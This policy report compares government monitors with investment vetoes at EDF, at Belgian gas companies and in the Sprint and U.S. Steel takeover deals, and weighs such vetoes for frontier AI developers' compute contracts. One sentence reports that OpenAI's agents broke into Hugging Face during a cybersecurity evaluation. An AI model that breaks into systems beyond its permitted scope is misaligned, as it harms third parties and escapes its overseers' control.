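# Government monitors inside frontier AI developers with power to veto investment

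## What a monitor with a veto is, and how AI developers invest

A government monitor with a veto is an official whom a state places inside a company to learn of its investments in advance, with the power to delay them or, in some cases, block them permanently. In France, a government commissioner at the electricity producer EDF may oppose investments. Many other outsiders have a standing role in a company and a duty to monitor it, but most have no power to stop anything it does.

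According to public reports up to early December 2026, no government official can veto investment at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the committee is part of the government.

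### The six parts of the power

Officials of this kind differ a good deal between countries and industries. Six features are enough to compare them.

1. Place in the company. The official may sit on the board with a vote, attend its meetings without one, keep an office on the premises, or simply receive the papers.
2. Information rights. These settle what the company must hand over, whether it must do so unasked, and how early. An official who gets the board papers the night before a meeting can make little use of a veto.
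3. Decisions covered. The power may reach every decision, only those above a certain sum, or a short list such as new plants and the sale of subsidiaries.
4. Yardstick. This is the written plan, rule or threshold against which the official judges a decision. Without one, an objection is only a second opinion on how to run the business.
5. Effect of an objection, and its time limit. The objection may delay the decision or block it. The rules also have to settle what silence means once the time limit has passed.
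6. Final decision and appeal. A minister, a regulator or a court may have the last word, and the company may or may not have somewhere to complain.

Suppose a developer plans to sign a five-year lease on $10 billion worth of chips. The government monitor attends board meetings without a vote and receives the draft contract three weeks before signing. The law covers any commitment above $1 billion, including this one. She compares the lease with a written limit on how much capacity the company may add before its safeguards pass a test, finds that the lease would exceed the limit, and objects. The company must then wait while a minister decides, within thirty days, whether to confirm or lift the objection. If he does nothing, the company may sign. If he confirms it, the company can go to court. Small changes in the rules would make this a very different power. For example, if the minister's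 silence counted as refusal, a slow ministry could block the lease without giving a reason.

### Reporting, delaying and blocking

A monitor who only reports can tell a minister, a regulator or the public what the company is about to do, but the company may go ahead in the meantime. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants something close to this at AI developers. People from independent organisations would work inside the company, where they would follow its internal messages, look through its logs and question its executives. They would know whom to call in government if something looked wrong, but they would have little authority themselves, and any intervention would take a separate government decision. Leicht prefers outsiders to officials partly to keep the state's chain of command from reaching directly into private companies. He concedes that much would depend on whoever runs the executive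 branch.

A monitor who can delay a decision has what lawyers call a suspensive objection, which holds the decision up until a higher authority confirms or lifts the objection. The strength of this power depends on how long the delay lasts. A week's pause matters little to a ten-year contract, but a pause that outlasts the supplier's offer ends the deal, even if it is legally only a delay. Managers who know that an official can hold them up for three months will probably talk to her before they take a plan to the board, so most of the power's effect may come without any formal objection.

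Strictly speaking, only a monitor who can block an investment has a veto. This is also the hardest power to give one person, because the official is then responsible for what the company did not build, and she will usually know its business less well than its managers do.

### What a frontier developer invests in

A frontier AI developer mostly rents its compute, the processing capacity on which it trains and runs its models, whereas an electricity company invests by building power stations that it then owns. The developer can buy or lease chips, lease data centres, or sign cloud contracts under which a supplier runs the machines and the developer pays for access. It then has to decide how much compute to give each training run (one continuous use of compute to produce or improve a model) and how to divide the total between research, safety work and customers.

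The fullest public record concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The table shows its largest contracts with named suppliers, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). TPUs are AI chips that Google designs.

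| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach |
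| Microsoft | Cloud capacity on Nvidia chips | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only on a material breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware. An official who reviewed the company's plans once a year would have learned of most of this increase after the company had signed the contracts. By 10 November, when Anthropic amended its filing, purchase commitments and leases together totaled $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half of that, $451.6 billion, falls due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion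 Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

These are commitments, and Anthropic's costs so far are much lower. Its compute cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is roughly four times that rate. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported, citing an amendment from eight days earlier, that $213.8 billion of the total depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. The regulatory condition suggests that a developer under a veto could sign a contract subject to the monitor's consent.

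For the rest, an objection is of little use once the contract is signed. An earlier draft of the prospectus put Anthropic's planned spending at $518 billion, about 80 per cent of which was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Under the Amazon contract, as is common in gas supply, Anthropic pays each year for what it uses and, if that falls short of the minimum, pays the difference, so stopping it from using the chips would not get its money back.

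OpenAI's numbers are of a similar size but rest on weaker evidence, mostly testimony and leaks. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a court in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a longer-term target of about $600 billion in February, and that the figure in a July presentation was $856 billion. OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a report based on unnamed sources that Dina (2026) relays in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. That figure is the cash the company loses after counting its income, rather than its spending on computing power, so it would shrink if sales rose, even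 if construction continued on every data centre.

### The developer's money and the supplier's

The same data centre can easily be counted twice, once as the supplier's building and again as the developer's rent. Amazon developed the Rainier campus to train and run Anthropic's models, and Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud services. Adding the cost of Rainier to the $110 billion would overstate what the two companies are investing together. The same pattern appears in OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and revenue of $13 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), a commentary that treats the leaked accounts as reported, not filed.

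So a monitor at Anthropic would see the cloud contract, but Amazon alone would decide whether to build the data centres. Amazon's formal influence over Anthropic is also limited. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, but its shares carry no votes and it has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to Mint's *Explained*. It does have financial influence, because it has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a set level of computing capacity. An official who delayed a lease might therefore delay the financing as well.

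UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will supply the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the capacity itself. The developer would then make more of the infrastructure decisions internally, where a monitor could see them. A law that let the monitor veto only capital expenditure, the usual meaning of investment at a utility, could miss a large part of the spending, because Anthropic counts much of its compute as a running expense, which it records as the capacity becomes available.

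### Who decides, and for how long

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and management runs the company from day to day. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which had two members at the time of Anthropic's October filing, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The board of a company like this would normally decide on a contract worth tens of billions, while management would probably decide the compute budget of a single training run.

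The two kinds of decision also bind the company for very different lengths of time. Anthropic attributes its present capacity to purchases it made 12 to 18 months earlier, and the contracts run for years after delivery. A training run occupies its chips until it ends, but the company can stop it early. The division of compute between uses is even easier to change. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and has software that spreads work across four families of chips, so in principle it can move capacity between customers and research without asking any supplier.

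Tom's Hardware calculated how that pool was divided in the first half of 2026, partly from its own estimates. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion and serving free users took at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. The breakdown does not list safety work separately. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so a monitor with a say in the split would need information that investors do not get.

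### Why anyone would step in before release

A government that only decides whether a company may release a finished model can't prevent damage the model does before then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation, which did not require a release decision.

Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from how a developer sets up a training run or the simulated tasks on which a model practises, so the time to intervene may be long before release. Developers also use models internally before releasing them. Within about a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it was already using a stronger model in-house on mathematical problems. If such a model helps to build its successor, which thezvi understands to be Anthropic's business plan, a check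 at release comes after much of that work. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the embedded evaluators that the company agreed to admit in November will begin with models in training and internal use.

None of this justifies a veto over chip leases. An official can test a finished model, but she can learn almost nothing from a lease for 2028 about what the company will train on the chips. Refusing the lease would reduce capacity for everyone, including customers and safety researchers, and given the lead times it would do little to prevent a dangerous training run next month. The better argument for a veto over these contracts is that it could slow AI development as a whole. Anthropic tells investors that access to compute is becoming the main constraint on AI development. If that is right, a state that wanted to slow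 development would find few other decisions so large, discrete and well documented.

A state worried about one particular model would need a veto over its training run. Blocking the run might cost the developer less than it sounds, at least at Anthropic, which reports more customer demand than it has compute to serve and could use the idle chips for paying customers. But a veto over training runs would be much harder to police than one over leases, which have a counterparty and a signing date, because a company can split a run in two, rename it or start it at any time.

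## Government commissioners in French and Belgian energy companies

A veto over investment is easier to enforce at an electricity company than at an AI developer, because a power station is much harder to disguise than a training run. France created such a veto at EDF in its energy transition law of August 2015. Belgium had created a similar power at two gas companies in 1994, with short deadlines but a vaguer test than the French one. The EU's highest court upheld the Belgian rules in 2002 and, on the same day, ruled against the rights that France had kept over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The court's reasons show what a European government has to write into such a power for it to survive a legal challenge.

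### The plan that EDF has to write

Article L311-5-7 of the French Energy Code applies to any company that generates more than a third of the country's electricity, which in practice means EDF. The company must write a strategic plan that fits the multi-year energy programme, the government's plan for the whole energy sector. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021*, the strategic plan lists the actions the company commits to taking to meet the programme's targets for security of supply and a more varied mix of power sources.

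The programme covers ten years, in two periods of five. It sets numerical targets and an indicative ceiling on public spending to meet them, and it must be compatible with France's carbon budget. The government sets energy policy in the programme, EDF turns it into commitments about its own plants, and the commissioner compares an individual investment with those commitments, so she doesn't need her own view of what French energy policy should be.

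EDF drafts the plan against which the commissioner will judge the company. This helps the state, because EDF can hardly complain that its own plan is unworkable, but it also gives EDF a reason to keep the wording vague. The energy minister provides a check by deciding whether the plan is compatible with the programme. A 2019 law strengthened this check. The plan must now cover both five-year periods, and EDF must publish it, leaving out only business secrets. If the plan doesn't fit the programme, the government can send EDF a formal notice and then, if necessary, impose sanctions.

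More than two years of the government's programme for 2019 to 2028 had passed before the minister found EDF's strategic plan compatible with it. The government adopted the programme on 21 April 2020, and EDF submitted its plan on 14 October. The minister issued the finding on 22 April 2021, in the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Décision du 22 avril 2021 relative au plan stratégique d'EDF* (2021).

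### From an objection to a revised plan

The power works in four steps.

1. EDF informs the commissioner of its investment decisions.
2. If carrying out a decision would be incompatible with the strategic plan, she may oppose it, giving her reasons.
3. The energy minister decides whether to confirm the objection.
4. If the minister confirms it, EDF can't go ahead unless it revises the plan.

A confirmed objection therefore doesn't permanently block an investment, which puts the power somewhere between a delay and a true veto. EDF can still propose a new plan that includes the project. However, the minister who confirmed the objection would also decide whether the new plan fits the programme, so EDF would do better to win the argument earlier. EDF must also change its published commitments before it spends money in a way that conflicts with them.

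In its 2021 plan, EDF promised to stop generating electricity at its coal plant in Cordemais, in western France, by 2026 at the latest. If the board had voted in 2022 to buy coal-handling equipment that would pay for itself only by 2032, the commissioner could have objected, citing the closing date. If the minister had agreed, EDF would have needed a plan with a later date to go ahead with the purchase, and the minister would have had to decide whether ten more years of coal fitted the programme.

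If the board had instead dropped an offshore wind farm, the commissioner would have had no investment to oppose, even though the plan made offshore wind a priority. Her power to block investments does not let her make EDF build anything.

### What the 2021 plan ruled out

EDF's commitments in the ministry's decision vary widely in precision, and those on plant closures are the most exact. EDF had to name the two reactors it would close in 2027 and 2028 at least three years before each shutdown. It could choose among seven named sites, but it couldn't close any site completely. It could run Cordemais after 2022 only if the country needed the plant for security of supply, and only within the legal limit on emissions. EDF could be this exact because it knew years ahead which plants it would be running, but an AI developer may not know what it will be running that far ahead.

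Other commitments are much less definite. EDF "wished" to become a major player in electric transport and to invest in low-carbon hydrogen through its subsidiary Hynamics. Hydropower would remain a pillar of its renewable generation. A commissioner could hardly find that a particular hydrogen plant or dam conflicted with such statements. She also could not object that EDF was paying too much for it, because the ministry's list of commitments contains no budget. Her power exists to protect energy policy, and spending decisions are left to EDF's board and owners.

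The decision also provided that if the government decided to close two further reactors in 2025 and 2026, EDF would have six months from the government's notice to update the plan.

### "May oppose" or "opposes"

Under the article, the commissioner "may oppose" ("peut s'opposer") an incompatible investment. Green members of the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, tried four times in eight months to change this to "opposes" ("s'oppose"), which would have obliged her to act. Baupin (2014), the rapporteur, who steers a bill through committee, first proposed the change in September in *Amendement n° 2215* and then withdrew it. A week later, Baupin, Abeille and colleagues (2014) proposed it again in *Amendement n° 2231*, and deputies rejected it. Duflot, Baupin and colleagues (2015) tabled it as *Amendement n° 657* in April and *Amendement n° 755* in May, and deputies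 rejected both.

The argument in all four versions is that the commissioner should immediately oppose any investment that is incompatible with the plan, because no reason can justify letting it through.

This argument has some merit. A minister can pressure an official who is free to stay silent, without anyone outside the government knowing. But the amendment would have removed less discretion than it seems to. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a conflict could have found the investment compatible, and the minister could still have declined to confirm an objection. The main gain would have been that the commissioner's silence implied a finding about the plan, which outsiders could check once EDF had to publish the plan.

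Barbara Pompili signed three of the four amendments. By April 2021 she was minister for ecological transition, and she found EDF's plan compatible with the programme. If the commissioner had opposed an EDF investment that year, she would have had to decide whether to confirm the objection.

What happened next to French nuclear policy is, I think, the best argument for "may".

A law of June 2023 dropped both the target of cutting nuclear power to half of French electricity and the ceiling on nuclear capacity, but EDF's published commitments still dated from a programme that included reactor closures. A commissioner without discretion might have had to oppose spending on reactors that the government now wanted to keep.

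The replacement programme, the third, did not arrive until 2026. The 2019 law had required Parliament to set the country's energy objectives by statute before July 2023. In April 2024 the government announced that it would issue a decree instead, and the sponsors of a later bill in the Assemblée nationale criticised this refusal to legislate. At a hearing there in 2026, the opening speaker described the new programme as a way to restart investment in low-carbon energy, especially nuclear power. A written plan keeps the commissioner from inventing her own policy, but it can lag behind the government's. Work to extend the life of a reactor due to close in 2027 would have conflicted with EDF's plan in 2021, but by 2026 it would probably have counted as government policy.

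### A power with no known use

There is no publicly known case of the commissioner opposing an EDF investment. Any influence she had on projects before they reached the board would have left no public trace.

EDF is also a poor test of what a commissioner can do, because the French state has many other ways to get what it wants there. In 2021 the state was already the majority shareholder. State auditors could examine the company's finances under decrees from the 1950s, and both Parliament and the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, could review its accounts and management. In 2023 the state bought out the remaining shareholders, and a sole owner hardly needs a commissioner to stop a project. The commissioner's power may still be useful to the energy minister, because the economy ministry manages the state's shares and the two ministries can disagree. In a company with private owners,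 the commissioner would have to rely much more on her formal powers.

### Belgium's two gas companies

Belgium's version comes closer to that situation, because the government designed it for companies it was handing over to private owners. Two royal decrees of June 1994 gave the state golden shares in SNTC, which owned pipelines that carried energy products around the country, and Distrigaz, which owned gas pipelines and storage. A golden share gives its holder control over named decisions, whatever the size of the holder's stake. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) reproduces the SNTC decree and describes the Distrigaz rules as essentially identical.

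The decrees gave the energy minister two powers. Under the first, the company had to notify the minister before selling the pipelines, pledging them as security or changing their use, and the minister then had 21 days to oppose the move.

The other power covered board decisions. The minister could appoint two representatives to attend board meetings as non-voting advisers. If they thought a decision went against the country's energy policy, including its aims for energy supply, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The request suspended the decision, which became final if the minister did not annul it within eight working days.

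If the board approves a contract on a Monday, the representatives have until Friday to refer it to the minister. If they wait until the last day, the minister has until the Wednesday of the week after next to decide. If the minister hasn't decided by then, the company can sign on Thursday, about two and a half weeks after the board's approval.

The decrees also prevented the company from avoiding scrutiny by leaving the representatives out of a meeting. If it failed to invite them, the four days for challenging a decision began only when one of them learned of it.

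The Belgian representatives had a wider scope than EDF's commissioner because they could refer any board decision, including decisions that involved no investment. But their test was weaker, because they could compare a decision only with the general lines of energy policy. In September 1998, four years after the decrees, the Belgian government told the European Commission that it had never used any of these rights.

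### Two judgments on the same day

The Commission, which enforces EU law, took Belgium to court anyway. It also brought a case against France over Elf-Aquitaine, where a 1993 decree had given the state a golden share. The European Court of Justice decided both cases on 4 June 2002. The table compares the two sets of rules, based on the Belgian judgment and *Commission v France* (2002).

| | SNTC and Distrigaz | Elf-Aquitaine |
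|---|---|---|
| Government seats on the board | Two, without a vote | Two, without a vote |
| What the minister could stop | Sale, pledge or change of use of strategic assets; board decisions contrary to energy policy | Shareholdings above a tenth, a fifth or a third; sale or pledge of majority stakes in four subsidiaries |
| Approval required in advance? | No | Yes for shareholdings, no for subsidiaries |
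| Stated test | The national interest in energy; energy policy, including supply | The national interest |
| Result | Upheld | Condemned |

EU law protects the free movement of capital between member states. A golden share restricts it even if the rules treat foreigners and nationals alike, because investors may hesitate to buy into a company whose decisions a minister can overturn. A government can defend the restriction on grounds such as public security, but it must show that the threat is genuine and sufficiently serious and that the measure goes no further than necessary. The Court readily accepted that keeping a country supplied with energy in a crisis was a valid aim, and it decided the two cases on how the governments had pursued it.

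### Why Belgium won

The Commission argued that a right to block decisions can't produce gas. EDF's commissioner has the same weakness, since a veto can't revive an abandoned wind farm. The Commission said that long-term supply contracts, more varied suppliers and a licensing system would do more for energy security, and that precise rules could protect the pipelines. The European Court of Justice replied that planning and licences might not allow a quick response to a particular emergency. It also thought that detailed rules for the whole industry would restrict companies more than a right to object in specific situations.

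Several features of the Belgian rules counted in their favour. The company did not need approval for its decisions, and the government had to intervene within strict time limits if it wanted to oppose one. The minister could act only if a decision threatened the aims of energy policy. He had to give formal reasons, and the company could challenge his intervention in court.

The Court was fairly generous to Belgium. It described the board power as covering specific management decisions about strategic assets, although the decree let the representatives refer any decision they considered contrary to energy policy. It also relied on the Belgian government's statements in the case, which the Commission had not contradicted, to establish the duty to give reasons and the right to go to court. A government drafting a new power would be safer putting that duty and that right into the text.

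### Why France lost

France told the Court that in a serious oil crisis it could secure its supplies only by requisitioning Elf's crude reserves abroad, and that this would work only if the company's headquarters stayed in France. It also denied that EU law required precise criteria for a minister's decision.

The European Court of Justice ruled against France. A requirement for prior approval needs objective criteria that companies know in advance, and the French decree referred only generally to the national interest. An investor who wanted more than a tenth of Elf could not tell when the minister would approve the purchase. In 1999 France had offered to require approval only where a purchase might disrupt oil supplies, but the Commission considered the change inadequate and went to court.

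The Court ruled against the French minister's power over Elf's subsidiaries because nothing limited the minister's discretion, even though the minister could only oppose a sale after the company had decided on it, much as in Belgium. Belgium's after-the-fact procedure helped its case, but it would not have been enough without the limits on when the minister could act. The Commission left the two non-voting government seats on Elf's board out of its complaint, so the Court did not rule on them.

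Before the Court ruled, Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer advised it that golden shares were not in themselves contrary to EU law, according to the European Court of Justice's *National regulations which prescribe 'golden shares'*. He recommended upholding both the French decree and the Belgian ones, Agence Europe's *Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer recommends the Court validates Portuguese, Belgian and French* reported. He argued that the EU treaty left each country free to organise the ownership of companies, provided that it treated foreigners and nationals alike. The judges, however, held that a country's system of ownership did not exempt it from the rules on capital.

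France's finance minister, Francis Mer, said the government could keep its golden share if it tied the rights more closely to oil supply, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *European Court of Justice criticizes French stake in TotalFinaElf*. He doesn't seem to have considered this urgent. Elf had by then merged into TotalFinaElf, and Mer told reporters that the new company had "the means to take care of its own future", The Independent reported.

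Belgium's success also depended on offering a defence. When the European Court of Justice later ruled against golden shares in Spain and the United Kingdom, the British government chose not to argue that an overriding public interest justified its rules, so the judges never considered the question.

By these standards the test at EDF is strong. A company can learn far more about what the state will oppose from a published plan with sites and closing dates than from Belgium's general reference to energy policy. But a clear test can't justify a power with the wrong purpose. In a Portuguese case decided the same day, the European Court of Justice repeated that a state's financial interests can never justify a restriction of this kind, so a government that blocked an investment to protect its own revenue could not use the defence that worked for Belgium.

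## Vetoes in American takeover agreements: Sprint and U.S. Steel

The American government can get a veto over a company's investments by contract, whereas a European government has to pass a law and may then have to defend it in court. The President can stop a foreign company from buying an American one, so the buyer may have to accept conditions on how it will run the business. SoftBank accepted such conditions in 2013 to buy the mobile operator Sprint. Nippon Steel accepted far wider ones in 2025 to buy U.S. Steel, where the President can now block plant closures and cuts in investment.

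### How a takeover review produces a contract

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a panel of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It can clear a purchase or refer it to the President, who may prohibit it under the Defense Production Act of 1950. It can also negotiate a national security agreement, a contract in which the companies make promises to the government in return for approval. Government departments then monitor whether the companies keep those promises.

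The committee's 2023 annual report to Congress listed several routine conditions, according to S&P Global (2025). The company might have to keep its operations in the United States, restrict whom it hires, seat a government-approved director or guarantee supplies to the government.

The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, an order of 13 June 2025, is the clearest example of the bargain. It prohibited the purchase unless the companies signed and kept to an agreement that closely matched a draft the government had given them that day. Under that wording, if the companies broke the agreement years later, the government could argue that the purchase itself had become illegal. The companies signed the same day, on terms "determined by the U.S. government", according to U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors.

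### Sprint's equipment purchases

SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, was taking over Sprint in a $20.1 billion deal, Connectivity Business reported. American officials worried about Chinese equipment in Sprint's network. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Sprint in Deal with U.S. Law Enforcement to Restrict China Gear* (2013), the House intelligence committee had named Huawei and ZTE as possible security risks, and by March 2013 company executives had promised its chairman, Mike Rogers, not to use Huawei equipment. Rogers wanted them to promise the same to the national security officials reviewing the deal.

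Sprint expected one of its ten directors to serve as "security director", subject to the government's approval, according to Fox Business' *U.S. Government Would Approve 'Security' Director at Sprint Amid Security Jitters*. The director would oversee Sprint's compliance with its national security agreement and be its contact with the departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, according to eWeek's *Sprint, Softbank Enter National Security Agreement, Move on to FCC*. Many CFIUS agreements require such a director, according to Lawfare.

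One director on a board of ten can't block a purchase, so any veto had to belong to the government itself. The evidence for a veto is weaker than the evidence for the director. International Business Times' *Softbank's Sprint Takeover Clears Security Hurdle In Deal With US* cites unnamed sources who said that the government would have a veto over Sprint's equipment purchases and would approve the members of a four-person national security committee, including the security director. It is unclear from their account whether the veto covered all equipment or only the more sensitive parts of the network.

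Another clause could force Sprint to spend money. If Sprint took control of its affiliate Clearwire, the government could make it remove certain equipment supplied by Huawei by the end of 2016. The same unnamed sources said replacing the equipment could cost about $1 billion.

If Huawei had sold the cheapest base stations, the government could still have stopped Sprint from buying them. Sprint would have bought from another supplier, probably at a higher price, and could still have built as large a network as it liked. The government also didn't need detailed criteria for refusing a purchase, since Congress had already named the suppliers it distrusted.

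### What U.S. Steel needs permission to do

Nippon Steel announced its bid for U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden prohibited the purchase in an order of 3 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025). In April President Trump gave CFIUS 45 days to review the deal again, and in June he approved it with conditions. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) describes this as the first time a President had reopened a review that a predecessor had closed.

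When the sale closed on 18 June, the government received its golden share, a single "Class G" share that it can't sell and that brings it no income, according to a memo by the law firm Cravath. The table lists the decisions that need consent under the company's June 2025 charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes at length.

| Decision that needs consent | Until when |
|---|---|
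| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
| Cutting employees' base salary | 18 June 2030 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised capital investment | No end date |
| Making a material acquisition of an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | No end date |
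| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | No end date |
| Setting average spot prices below 85 per cent of a market index over six months | No end date |
| Making material changes to where it gets raw materials and steel, unless they benefit the company | No end date |
| Taking direct aid from the Japanese government, with exceptions for research and ordinary loans | No end date |
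| Ignoring the monitoring departments' recommendations on trade cases | No end date |
| Changing the charter | No end date |

The limits on plants make exceptions for temporary idling and for events outside the company's control. Otherwise, under the charter, anything the company does without the required consent is void from the start. A firm that bought a steel mill from U.S. Steel without the President's approval might therefore not own it.

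The promised investment comes to about $11 billion by 2028, including the first spending on a new plant that U.S. Steel would finish after that year. Holland and Alper reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the total at $14 billion, which probably includes the rest of the spending on that plant. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that he knew of no earlier CFIUS case with a capital spending requirement. Some of the other limits may cost the company little. An analyst at S&P Global thought the price floor would rarely matter, because U.S. Steel sells much of its steel at fixed prices and already ties its market-based sales to an index.

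While Donald Trump is President, the charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" or someone he designates. Under any other President, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. Spotlight PA (2025) pointed out that this wording contradicts the White House's claim that the power belongs to "whoever the president is".

Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, assigned the government's consent powers and board seat to two officials on 20 November, five months after the sale. William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, would exercise the consent powers. David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, would join the board. The board had seven members in July, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors*. The companies had said that the government would appoint an "independent director".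 Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel, but he is a government lawyer and keeps the seat only while he works for the government.

The company got one useful safeguard, a rule that nobody connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management, may act as the President's designee. Without it, a President could have given the veto to a shareholder who had recently been fighting the board.

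### The Granite City plant

In an August 2025 letter, members of Congress from steel-producing districts complained that nobody had explained how the share would work in practice (Office of Rep. Mrvan, 2025). The share was first tested a few weeks later.

In September, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, probably in November. It planned to move the work to Gary, Indiana, and continue processing slabs near Pittsburgh, according to SteelOrbis' *US Steel decides to keep Granite City Works operating*. On 19 September it reversed the decision and promised to keep supplying Granite City with slabs "indefinitely". According to Value the Markets' *US Steel changes course and will keep processing raw steel*, the company said it had found a "solution" but did not say what it was.

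Three days later, the White House gave its own explanation, claiming in a statement quoted by Transport Topics that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". Lutnick had told the company that Trump would use the golden share, according to the Associated Press's *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel’s decision to stop processing steel* (2025).

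In January 2026, U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, denied that the President had vetoed the decision, in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He also said the company had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel. Both men could be right, since a threat is not a formal veto. But demand in January doesn't explain why the company dropped its plan in September, within weeks of announcing it. The White House's account fits that timing better.

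The threat also left open whether the charter barred U.S. Steel from ending slab processing at Granite City. The charter prohibits idling the plant before June 2027 but allows temporary idling, and the company could have argued that ending slab processing did not amount to idling the plant. A written refusal might have forced the government to explain why the ban applied, but the company gave way after a message from Lutnick, so nobody had to interpret the charter.

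### Use of the share since then

At an event in June 2026 to mark a year since the sale, a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used the share. "A little bit," he answered, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He then suggested that it had not needed to, because the two sides had mostly agreed. He described an approach he called "noses in, fingers out", in which officials talk to the company's managers when it considers cuts and encourage them to grow instead.

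One would expect a strong veto to work roughly like this, but it makes the share's effect almost impossible to measure. On the day of the event, U.S. Steel gave details of a new $2.5 billion mill near Pittsburgh. Lutnick's encouragement may have helped, but the company had already promised to invest more than four times that amount by the end of 2028.

The share may also have drawn the President closer to the company's pay negotiations. *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article reprinted by Portside, described how the agreement complicated that year's talks with the United Steelworkers, both at U.S. Steel and at its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the agreement put Trump in a difficult position. A President who can forbid pay cuts and closures will find it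 hard to tell steelworkers that he has no role in their contract. On 19 November, the company and the union reached a tentative agreement on a four-year contract covering about 11,200 workers, according to U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel and United Steelworkers Reach Tentative Agreement* (2026). On pay, the charter requires the President's consent only for cuts in base salary, so a pay rise would not have needed it.

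### Stopping spending and stopping cuts

Sprint's agreement could stop the company from spending money, whereas U.S. Steel's charter mostly restricts spending cuts. Under the charter's clause on capital spending, U.S. Steel needs permission to spend less than it promised or to delay the spending. Only the clause on acquisitions clearly lets the President block an investment.

Either kind of veto could be applied to an AI developer. A government worried about safety would want to hold up a chip lease or a training run. A government that wanted more data centres might prefer U.S. Steel's clause on capital spending. A developer bound by such a clause would need the President's consent to slow its own construction, even if it wanted to do so because its safeguards had failed a test. Whoever drafts a veto over "investment decisions" therefore has to say whether it covers a decision to invest less.

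The Sprint agreement is the closer model for a safety veto, but the government used it to choose between suppliers, so Sprint could comply by buying the same amount of equipment elsewhere. A similar clause at Anthropic could stop the company from buying from a particular chipmaker or cloud provider without limiting its total compute.

### Where the bargaining power came from

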